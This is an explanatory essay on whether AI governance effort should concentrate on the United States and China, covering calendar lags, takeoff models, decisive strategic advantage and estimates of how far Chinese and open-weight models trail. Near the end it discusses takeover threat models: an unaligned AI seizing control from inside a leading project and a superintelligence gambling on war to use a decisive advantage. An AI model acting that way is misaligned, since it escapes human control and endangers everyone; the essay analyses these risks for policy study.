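# Short AI timelines and the lag of trailing states: the case for concentrating governance effort on the United States and China

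## What the argument says

AI governance is the work of steering how governments and companies build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, treaties, technical standards, export rules or advice to officials. The people who do and fund this work have to choose which governments to focus on. Some of them, especially among those most worried about advanced AI, would favor the United States and China over all other countries. This is because they expect AI to transform the world within a few years, and they expect the countries that are behind today to still be behind when the decisive choices are made.

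"Transformative AI" here means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A person's "timelines" are the probabilities they assign to different dates for its arrival, and "short" timelines put its arrival within a few years. A frontier state is one whose companies or agencies build AI at or near the highest capability in the world. Today the frontier states are the United States and China. Every other country, including both Japan and Chad, is a trailing state, however much AI it uses.

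### The premises

The argument has four steps:

1. Transformative AI will arrive within a few years.
2. Trailing states will still be behind when the outcome is settled.
3. The actors who settle the outcome will be American and Chinese.
4. Effort does most good in the places where the outcome is settled.

Governance effort should therefore go to the United States and China.

Writers on AI risk usually use "the outcome" to mean whether people keep control over AI systems and who holds power afterwards. The outcome is settled once later choices can do little to change it. People who think this could happen quickly often expect a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to surpassing human experts in every field. Whoever came through a takeoff first might hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom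 coined that phrase in 2014, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay that treats the possibility of such an advantage as a premise that needs its own defense. The four steps above don't depend on that premise. They require only that the leaders make choices in those years whose effects nobody can later undo, such as a loss of control over their own systems.

Short timelines alone do not establish premise 2. If transformative AI is three years away, a country ten years behind will not catch up in that time, but one that stays six months behind will have it six months after the leader. Whether that delay matters depends on how fast events move once the leader has transformative AI.

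Short timelines support premise 3 more strongly, because they leave little time for new contenders to appear. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a research note on when to spend resources on AI risk, considers a world in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027. According to the note, transformative AI in that world will "very likely" come from one of the current front-runners in the United States. That prediction leaves out China, and the note lists building up AI safety work in China among the projects that look better on longer timelines. Taken to its extreme, the reasoning favors concentrating on the United States alone. The case for including China depends on slightly longer timelines, or on the view that a close second can still change what the leader does.

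Premise 4 is about what Forethought calls leverage, which is how much a unit of effort improves the outcome if a given timeline turns out to be true. It is probably the easiest of the four premises to accept without noticing. Powerful governments are clearly important, but they can also be hard to influence.

### What it means to be behind

A country can stay exactly one year behind the leader in AI while the difference in what their systems can do keeps growing, provided that progress at the front is speeding up. The calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, stays constant while the capability gap, which is the distance between them at one moment, widens. Similarly, a car that stays ten minutes behind another is 5 kilometers back when both travel at 30 kilometers an hour, and 20 kilometers back when both travel at 120. Observers with the same data may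 therefore disagree about whether a country is keeping pace, depending on which measure they use.

Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. For example, a car 20 kilometers behind would need ten minutes at 120 kilometers per hour and twenty minutes at 60.

People can also confuse a state's building lag with its access lag. The building lag is how far behind the state is in training its own AI models. The access lag is how far the best model it can obtain and run is behind the leading ones. Smartphones show the difference, since hardly anyone could build one from parts, but most people in rich countries can buy last year's model and so have an access lag of only a year. A state might rent an AI model from a foreign company or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware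 can run it.

Russia lags far behind in building AI but much less in access to it. The Higher School of Economics, a state university in Moscow, puts the country three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. But Russian companies offer products that use newer technology. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*, tests by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta traced T-Bank's T-Pro 2.0 to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. The telecoms company MTS had built its model on an earlier Qwen. GigaChat, from the bank Sber, was the only technically home-grown system, and it failed at fairly basic tasks.

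For Russia, premise 2 may not depend much on timelines. Aleksei Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames the country's technological stagnation on the concentration of political power in a small circle, and it isn't clear that a few more years would change that.

Premise 2 is much easier to defend for the building lag than for the access lag. If control over the outcome comes from training the most capable systems, the building lag is the lag that matters. But the access lag matters too if much depends on who can use AI to defend a power grid or run a ministry, and a state can shorten that lag with money and a willing supplier. Followers can also shorten the building lag by distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

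### Who holds it

People state the conclusion more often than they set out the full argument for it. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (July 2025), Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, described it as the conventional wisdom of the field: "the policies of the US and perhaps China matter above all else". Leicht agrees that policy in the places where companies develop AI has outsized leverage over the entire world. But he argues that the many countries that do not develop frontier systems also matter greatly for how AI affects people's lives, above all the "middle powers", advanced economies such as Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe. The disagreement is partly about which outcomes count. Someone concerned with human control of AI and someone concerned with wages in Osaka can name different governments as the ones that matter and both be right.

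Leicht's own analysis is less comforting for the middle powers than that reply suggests. A superpower that sees AI mainly as a weapon will restrict its best models to a few trusted partners. If it sees AI as something like oil, it will sell to whoever can pay. If its view is somewhere in between, it can trade access for allegiance. The choice will depend on how useful AI proves in war, how far the best models stay ahead of widely available ones, and whether American-controlled chips remain scarce. In every case a middle power needs chips, models or a connection to someone else's servers, and Leicht concludes that its access depends on the foreign and trade policies of the great powers. So Washington and Beijing partly decide how long everyone else's access lag is. Leicht wrote the essay to get the middle powers' attention, but their dependence on the great powers supports premise 3.

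Adam Segal nearly states premise 2 in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. He argues that middle powers "will never be able to catch up" if building models keeps requiring colossal amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if AI can speed up its own development. Segal does not take either condition for granted. Kirill Chernovol, a Russian researcher, similarly forecasts in the Gaidar Institute's *The U.S. and China have formed a duopoly* (2026) that the two leaders will most likely keep their lead, because catching up takes investment in computing that most countries cannot afford.

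*AI policy in the US government*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers, calls the federal government "likely to be the most consequential regulator of AI in the world" because it has jurisdiction over the most prominent AI companies and over key parts of the chip supply chain. That reason supports focusing on the United States even if timelines are long. Another 80,000 Hours guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, also considers timing. It says that readers who expect the most important decisions within three to five years should consider shorter degrees, fellowships and congressional staff jobs. The nonprofit's *China-related AI safety and governance* ranks AI among the most important parts of the US-China relationship, and brings in the EU and the UK only "insofar as" they influence advanced AI development.

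*Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?*, a post from about 2022, collects arguments on both sides of that question. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most tasks.) One argument against is that EU legislation will not affect the outcome enough to justify the effort. The author calls this particularly strong for timelines under about five years, because a law would not have time to take effect and change the industry. The author believes that the EU is relevant on balance, but reports that the arguments on the list had already "affected career and funding decisions". Because this version of the argument depends on lawmaking being slow, it also applies to Congress. Someone who takes it seriously should probably prefer the White House to Congress, since 80,000 Hours describes the White House as one of the few places in the US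 government able to respond to an AI crisis within hours.

Money and staff have been moving toward Washington. Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has set up a US AI policy team and expects the new grantmakers to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year (*Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*). GovAI, a think tank with offices in London and Washington, calls its year-old Washington office "central to our plans and ambitions" and may expand its US policy team from six researchers to dozens (*Head of US Policy*). Neither organization says it is acting on short timelines, and a funder could expand its work in Washington simply because the AI companies fall under US jurisdiction.

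Leicht wrote in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026) that technologists and national security specialists who take advanced AI seriously "have moved to US and China policy". AI safety advocates still work in middle powers, but mostly in the hope of influencing American and Chinese developers. Leicht wants them to work on the middle powers' own interests instead, and gives no figures for how the effort is now divided.

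The same beliefs can support a different program. Short timelines, fast takeoff and decisive strategic advantage became popular ideas in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts, and contributed to a strategy of stopping China from reaching AGI first. Someone could concentrate governance effort on the United States and China without supporting that strategy, for example to get the two governments to strike a deal.

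### How much follows

"Effort should go to the United States and China" can mean that only these two states matter, that they deserve most of the effort, or that they deserve more than they now get. People switch between these claims, but evidence for one may not support another.

One effective lever in a trailing state would refute the claim that only the United States and China matter. Those two states could still deserve most of the effort even if there were several such levers. Whether they deserve more than they get now depends on how many people already work on them, which the premises don't cover. Suppose that 100 people work on AI governance and that 80 of them should work on the two frontier states. If 90 do so today, ten should move elsewhere. If 40 do, another 40 should join them.

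Actual practice fits the weaker versions of the argument best. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) explains that when the organization created its US team, it kept a separate team called "AI Governance & International Policy". A funder convinced that only two states mattered would have little reason to define a team so broadly.

### Where the objections fall

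Doubts about dates bear on premise 1. Segal's warning that superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every field) "is not a given" is a plain case. Chatham House, the London think tank, suggests that the AI race may become multipolar if current trends continue, with a wider range of countries developing competitive AI ecosystems. This also belongs under premise 1, though it resembles an objection to premise 2, because trends take years to play out. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 can accept all of it and reply that it comes too late. An objection to premise 2 has to hold even if timelines are short. For example, open-weight models and distillation may keep followers close enough to matter, or the outcome may take so long to settle that a lag of a year or two is harmless.

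Critics of premise 3 point to what trailing states already control. *Middle powers in AI governance*, a post from about 2024 by someone who had worked in the government of such a country, says that debates "(rightly)" focus on the superpowers, but adds that the supply chain for AI computing runs through South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose export restrictions could affect who gets to develop future systems. Short timelines do not weaken this objection, because a government can block a shipment without training a model. But these governments may be unwilling to do so. The 2022 post on the EU mentions the Dutch company ASML's near monopoly in the machines that print the most advanced chips, but expresses doubt that a bloc so divided and so committed to open trade could ever use it. Leicht grants that such countries have "real leverage" but calls using it "economically suicidal".

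Europe can also influence companies through its market, because those that want European customers may end up following European rules everywhere (the Brussels Effect). But Leicht thinks a frontier developer that finds a rule too annoying can now enlist the US administration against it.

Premise 3 also faces the objection that companies, rather than states, will settle the outcome. Segal notes that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025. He also describes the leading developers as geopolitical actors in their own right. If that is correct, some of the effort aimed at the US government should be aimed at these companies instead, but there is no particular reason to redirect it to the European Union.

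Someone could accept all of this about power and still reject premise 4. Most US federal jobs require citizenship, as 80,000 Hours points out, so a Dutch or Korean specialist may well do more good at home. An extra person may also make more difference where few others are working. The 2022 post counted about five full-time people from the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good, working on AI governance in the EU, so a sixth might have helped a lot. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that the superpowers have chosen self-interest over cooperation on safety, so the middle powers must now build international safety frameworks. If the superpowers are that unwilling, effort in Washington and Beijing will achieve less than premise 4 assumes. That would still leave unexplained how a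 framework without them could restrain the companies that build the most capable systems.

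## When a lag of months is enough to decide the outcome

How much a trailing state's lag matters depends on how long the lag is compared with takeoff. A country six months behind would go through nearly all of a ten-year takeoff alongside the leader, but in a three-month takeoff the leader would finish before that country had begun.

People who say that a lead of months could be decisive usually expect takeoff to be short enough to leave followers far behind in capability, and expect the leader to be able to turn that gap into control over everyone else. These expectations need separate evidence, and the case for the second is weaker.

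### Where the comparison comes from

In the chapter on decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared the length of an AI takeoff with the gap between leading projects. He found that the runner-up in past technology projects was typically a few months to a few years behind. A takeoff shorter than that gap would end before the second project's takeoff began. Even if the two overlapped, the second project could still be far inferior when the first reached superintelligence, because progress would be accelerating and the leader would be further ahead. Bostrom also listed factors that would change the gap, such as how quickly ideas spread and whether governments seize the winnings. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarizes the chapter for an online reading group.

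The chapter is about projects, which could be quite small, and the best-known reply is that a small group probably couldn't outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a guest contribution to Grace's post that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. In his view, the group gains more by selling its technology than by hoarding it, and even with better tools it does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. He also thought governments would probably confiscate a dominant firm's assets before it could overpower them.

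A frontier state is in a much better position, because a country with a quarter of the world's output would only have to triple its productivity to match all the others combined. Christiano later agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less time as progress sped up. So the reply is a stronger objection to a company taking over the world than to a state doing so.

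Other critics object to the speed. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it "simply absurd" that AI could go from clearly subhuman to obviously superhuman in hours or days, because science and engineering do not work on such timescales. The essay also appeals to sixty years of slow but steady progress in AI, an argument that is much less persuasive now than when it was written. The essay may well be right about hours and days, but a lead of months could still be decisive in a takeoff that lasted a year or more.

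*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a lead of months could be enough to decide the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, assumed for the sake of argument that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. The post argues that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo gave the Germany of 1939 roughly a 90 percent chance against the whole world of 1910. That estimate is generous, because German tanks and aircraft would soon have run short of fuel and parts. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough at the faster pace. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would get this far ahead at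 30 percent or more.

The leading project could stay ahead without out-innovating the rest of the world. In Kokotajlo's toy model, each project can use all published ideas plus its own secret ones, so the leader benefits from everyone else's published research while keeping its own secret. Spies and leaks would erode its lead, but perhaps slowly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Rivals could form a coalition, but Kokotajlo thought that sharing AI research would be harder to organize than a trade embargo.

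One of the post's illustrations overstates the leader's advantage. In it, a one-year lead shrinks to six months midway through takeoff, and Kokotajlo equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months are equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. They reach the thirty-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster.

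Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake and withdrew a key step of the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project holds 100 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals find 50 ideas a year, they are two years behind. If they speed up to 500 a year, the same 100 ideas put them only ten weeks behind. A lead in time therefore shrinks as progress speeds up, unless the leader's private stock of ideas grows just as fast.

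How the leader's calendar lead changes during a takeoff depends on where its ideas come from. If every project kept everything secret, the leader's stock of ideas would grow fast enough to hold the lead constant. But if 90 percent of the leader's new ideas came from public research, which helps everyone equally, the lead would shrink dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo still believed that faster progress shortens the lead needed for a decisive advantage. He guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain such an advantage.

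### A model of leader and follower

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, expressed the comparison as equations in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan was studying how long two rival powers could sustain an agreement to pause frontier AI, but the same equations describe a race. Their inputs are illustrative. Gan took the length of takeoff, the follower's lag and its catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organization, and assumed most of the rest. The model can therefore be used to work out what a given lag would imply, but not to estimate how far behind any real country is. Because of the shared inputs, it also isn't independent support for Kokotajlo's views.

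Capability in the model is an index, F. It is 0 when AI automates machine learning engineering and 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. The leader advances at the speed

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the leader's stock of computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share of it that goes into research on stronger models, which is one half when the leader goes at full speed. The exponent ε is also one half, so four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. φ(F) is how productive research is with help from models at level F, and it rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. Progress accelerates because the leader accumulates chips and better models speed up research. By the end of an 18-month takeoff, the leader is moving about 28 times as fast as at the start. It takes 15 months to reach the halfway point and three more to finish.

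The follower, whose capability is B, has two sources of progress:

dB/dt = own research + δ × (F − B)

The same law describes the follower's own research and the leader's, but the follower has much less computing power. The other term in the follower's progress is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Each month diffusion closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap, so it slows as the gap narrows.

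In Gan's calibration, δ is 10.6 percent a month, and diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. The follower's own research moves only as fast as it would with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Gan solved for these values, rather than measuring them, so that the follower would start six months behind, keep pace at first, and need twelve months to catch a leader that stops.

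Now suppose that the follower's calendar lag never changes. When the leader finishes an 18-month takeoff, a follower six months behind is where the leader was in month 12. Gan's equations give the leader's position after t months of a takeoff lasting T months as

F(t) = −log₁₀[1 − 0.9 × (2^(t/12) − 1) / (2^(T/12) − 1)]

The table shows where this puts followers when the leader reaches 1.0. The figures are calculated from the paper's equations and do not appear in the paper.

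| Follower's calendar lag | Follower's index, 18-month takeoff | Follower's index, 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 6 months | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 12 months | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 18 months | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The index is easier to interpret through research productivity. With the same compute, AI at 0.29 makes research about twice as productive as it was at the start of takeoff, while AI at 1.0 makes it ten times as productive. An index of 0.29 does not mean the follower has 29 percent of the leader's power. The follower stays six months behind, but the capability gap grows from 0.06 to 0.71.

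For countries much further back, the exact lag hardly matters. A state more than 18 months behind would not even have automated machine learning engineering when the leader finished. This strongly supports premise 2 if takeoff is that short.

A longer takeoff helps the follower only to a limited extent, because the refitted model still has compute doubling every six months, which concentrates progress near the end. Doubling the takeoff to 36 months moves the six-month follower from 0.29 to 0.40, and by the same formula no takeoff, however long, would bring it above about 0.44. If compute did not grow, the six-month follower would reach about 0.60 in a 36-month takeoff. The outcome therefore depends on how sharply progress accelerates as well as on how long takeoff lasts.

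Forecasts of takeoff length vary widely. Gan reports that the median forecasts published with the AI Futures Project's model range from 9 to 18 months, while the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. In a nine-month takeoff, a follower six months behind would finish at 0.12.

The constant lag is also a simplification. Kokotajlo's correction suggests that the lag should shrink, and in Gan's model it does, but only slightly. If the two speed equations are solved together for a full-speed race, the follower is at just over 0.35 when the leader finishes, or about five months behind. Diffusion strengthens as the gap widens, but not enough to offset the leader's acceleration.

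### Why a six-month lag can take twelve months to close

Suppose that the leader stops. To keep the mathematics simple, let the follower's own research run at a constant speed a, and let G₀ be the capability gap at the moment of the halt. The gap G then shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −a − δG

The solution is G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ. Setting it to zero gives the catch-up time,

T* = ln(1+u)/δ

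where u = δG₀/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts.

Before the halt, a follower that was keeping pace moved at speed a + δG₀. At that speed it would close the gap in G₀/(a + δG₀) months, which is its calendar lag. But the follower slows down as it catches up, because it has less left to learn from the leader. The catch-up time divided by the lag is (1+u)ln(1+u)/u, which is greater than one whenever there is any diffusion.

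For a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve months, u must be about 3.9 and δ about 0.133. With these values, roughly 80 percent of the follower's progress before the halt comes from the leader. After the halt, the follower closes the first half of the gap in just under four months and the second half in more than eight. By the end it relies only on its own research and progresses at about a fifth of its original speed.

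A follower with no research of its own would never catch up with the leader, since T* grows without limit as a approaches zero. But at this rate of diffusion, it would close 90 percent of the gap in about 17 months. That figure may matter more to many trailing states, because they want AI that is good enough for their purposes and are not trying to overtake anyone.

At the other extreme, Gan considers a follower that has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it, but is six months behind. If the leader stopped, this follower would catch up in 4.4 months. The same six-month lag can therefore give a leader that stops anything from 4.4 to 12 months, depending on how the follower has been making progress. A country that mostly copies can be the same number of months behind as one that does its own research, but it would take much longer to overtake a leader that stopped.

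The follower's catch-up time also shrinks if both countries pause research but keep building data centers. A follower that secretly restarted research at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. If it restarted after one year it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74 months. The capability gap is the same each time, but compute grows sixteenfold over two years, which makes the follower's own research four times as fast. The extra chips do not speed up diffusion. Quadrupling *a* in the simple formula gives about 5.1 months, fairly close to the 5.74 months from Gan's full model.

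This shrinking window is the "clock" in Gan's title. The less time a country has to respond to cheating, the more monitoring is needed to deter cheating. In the main example, monitoring costs more than either side gains from the agreement once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts.

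Gan also finds that a leader can slow down and still keep its lead, as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the calibration, this takes only about 0.86 percent of the leader's compute. A leader can also gain time by holding the follower back. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises the initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, and halving diffusion raises it to 14.9 months. Equal percentage cuts to the follower's own research speed or to diffusion add about the same amount of time, roughly 0.6 months for a 10 percent cut.

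### From a lead to control

None of this shows that the leader would end up in control. Gan says explicitly that the model assumes this step. It treats a country as having lost its strategic position once a rival passes its paused frontier, although nothing in the equations causes that loss. In one simulation, the follower breaks a 36-month pause at the start and overtakes the waiting leader. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches 1.0 first, in month 39.6, so the follower gains nothing by cheating if what matters is finishing first.

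Another assumption affects the results more. Gan's baseline assumes that the danger from both countries' AI ends when either country finishes its takeoff, for example because the winner shuts down the other program. Under that assumption, a full-speed race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, and a 24-month pause by both countries reduces it to 7 percent. If the follower instead completes its own takeoff, the chance is 99 percent without the pause and 79 percent with it. These probabilities are illustrative, but most of the pause's benefit evidently depends on the winner being able and willing to control the loser.

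Under the same baseline, a domestic safety rule that caps monthly risk in the leading country lowers the danger from its own AI but raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The cap slows the leader late in takeoff, when systems are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is among those who expect a lead to bring control. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". In another passage, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. That fits the table above, in which a follower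 three months behind loses half the index. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) mentions another possible reason why a short lead could be decisive, which is that a small initial lead might compound into a much larger one.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how AI capability is supposed to become power. AI automates most or all labor, and large numbers of AI systems working together speed up economic growth and technological progress. The resulting economic and technological superiority then becomes military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this would let the winner of the race dominate everyone else, partly because the lead may be small and turning it into military strength may be slow.

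For a close follower, deployment is probably the strongest of these doubts. Even after AI produces a superhuman weapon design, someone still has to build the factories, test the weapon and train people or machines to use it. If this takes the leader two years after takeoff ends, a follower that stays six months behind would spend the last eighteen months of that period with AI at least as capable as the leader's was at the start. The leader's systems would have improved in the meantime, and they might shorten the two years by running the factories themselves. Still, the follower's lag should be compared with the combined length of takeoff and the military build-up.

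Two years of build-up could save China from American domination if China is six months behind, but would not help a state that is ten years behind. This objection therefore weakens the case for expecting a single winner but leaves premise 2 mostly intact.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes American policymakers and companies for assuming that a temporary speed advantage will become a permanent strategic one. It points to efficiency gains that let competitors reach the frontier with far fewer resources. But this evidence comes from years of ordinary progress, when followers had time to benefit from those gains. In an 18-month takeoff they would have much less time, and half of the leader's progress would come in the last three months.

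The early atomic age is the obvious historical test. The United States had a four-year lead in nuclear weapons, and it did not come to dominate the world. Readers of Grace's post disagreed about whether it could have. One thought it might have succeeded by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and had decent air defenses by 1945. A third cited Bostrom's point that a risk-averse government may refuse to start a war it has an even chance of losing, but an AI with different goals might accept the gamble. For this and other reasons, Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage.

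A modern leader would also face other countries' nuclear weapons. It would have to destroy or intercept nearly all of them, including those on submarines, and be confident of success before it tried. Aschenbrenner believes the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". That may be true if the gap in technology is large enough, but nobody can test it in advance, and the sensors and interceptors would take time to deploy.

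Fear of such an advantage could lead to war before any country had it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the risks of a race, because a country that expects its rival to gain the power to dominate it has a reason to attack first. A follower six months behind would have that long to consider attacking.

Nuclear weapons also complicate the division between frontier and trailing states. Russia, France, Britain, India and Pakistan trail in AI but have nuclear weapons, so any of them could be years behind and still be too dangerous to conquer. This is a reason to include them in negotiations over how a leader may use its advantage, although their weapons would not help the leader keep control of its own AI.

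Even without any resistance, better models may not make a country more powerful. Grace points out that AI could be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if different people and organizations control the copies. This is what usually happens with new technologies. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that China's leading models were several months or more behind America's, but that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, research and government rather than build AGI. A country that did this well with slightly older models could become stronger than one whose best models stayed in a few laboratories.

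Armed forces have a similar problem. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that military advantage will depend partly on whether institutions can build commercial models into their work without letting suppliers constrain their decisions. Its example is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, where evidently a frontier state could have the world's best models and still disagree with their makers about how to use them.

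A trailing state can make up for a modest gap by adopting AI well. Good adoption is less likely to make up for the gap at the end of Gan's 18-month takeoff, when the leader's AI makes research five times as productive as the AI of a follower six months behind. A trailing state could use last year's models very well and still be unable to counter a weapon, or match a scientific method, that only this year's models could invent.

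If no country can dominate the rest, the losers of the race may eventually catch up, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. But catching up would not help if the leader lost control of its own systems. In 2019 Kokotajlo worried less about a human group taking over the world than about an unaligned AI doing so from inside the leading project. Slow deployment and nuclear deterrence might hinder such an AI too, but trailing states could not decide whether the leading project took the risk of building it.

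## How far behind the followers are

Gan assumed that the follower was six months behind the leader. Most estimates put the best Chinese models two to eight months behind the best American ones, and in a short takeoff the outcome differs greatly across that range. Gan's equations put a follower two months behind at 0.60 on the capability index when the leader finishes an 18-month takeoff, and a follower eight months behind at 0.21. France is about a year behind. The evidence for most other countries is poor.

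### China and the open-weight models

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model then available and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. On average, that date was seven months earlier. The gap was never shorter than four months, and it reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4. The newest models in the comparison are from December 2025. By then, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was about eight months.

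Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. Open models trailed by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch's test for catching up is lenient. It recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the scores, and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. If the open model's own score had to be higher, the lag would be six months.

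For more recent models, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each major open-weight model, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, looked for the first publicly available proprietary model with at least the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

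Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. A lag grows by a day every day until the follower's next release, so launch-day figures understate the follower's typical lag. China's building lag had been shorter still, at about 52 days, when Moonshot unveiled the model on October 23 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

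Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag are now nearly the same. They differed more in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, came out only 71 days behind the closed leaders. Llama's short lag, together with Epoch's lenient test, probably explains why Epoch's early figures are three months for open-weight models and seven months for Chinese ones.

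The US government's estimates are longer. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability A, each task has a difficulty D, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(A − D))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from the test results, then looks for an older American model of similar ability. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, from eight months earlier. Based on the estimated scores, GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, had roughly 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, from June, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a six-month lag. The second assessment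 left out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek had done badly, so the drop from eight months to six may partly reflect the change in tests. CAISI is part of the US government, which would like America to be ahead, but it committed to its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 in advance.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses a different method to arrive at a 4.4-month lag between open and closed models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times human experts on tasks and finds the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, fitted trends to METR's data for open and closed models. The closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

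### Why the estimates differ

Different tests can give the same model very different lags. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the model upset estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous scaling01, put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, based on a preliminary score for the latter. Raschka's figure, on a third index, is 95 days.

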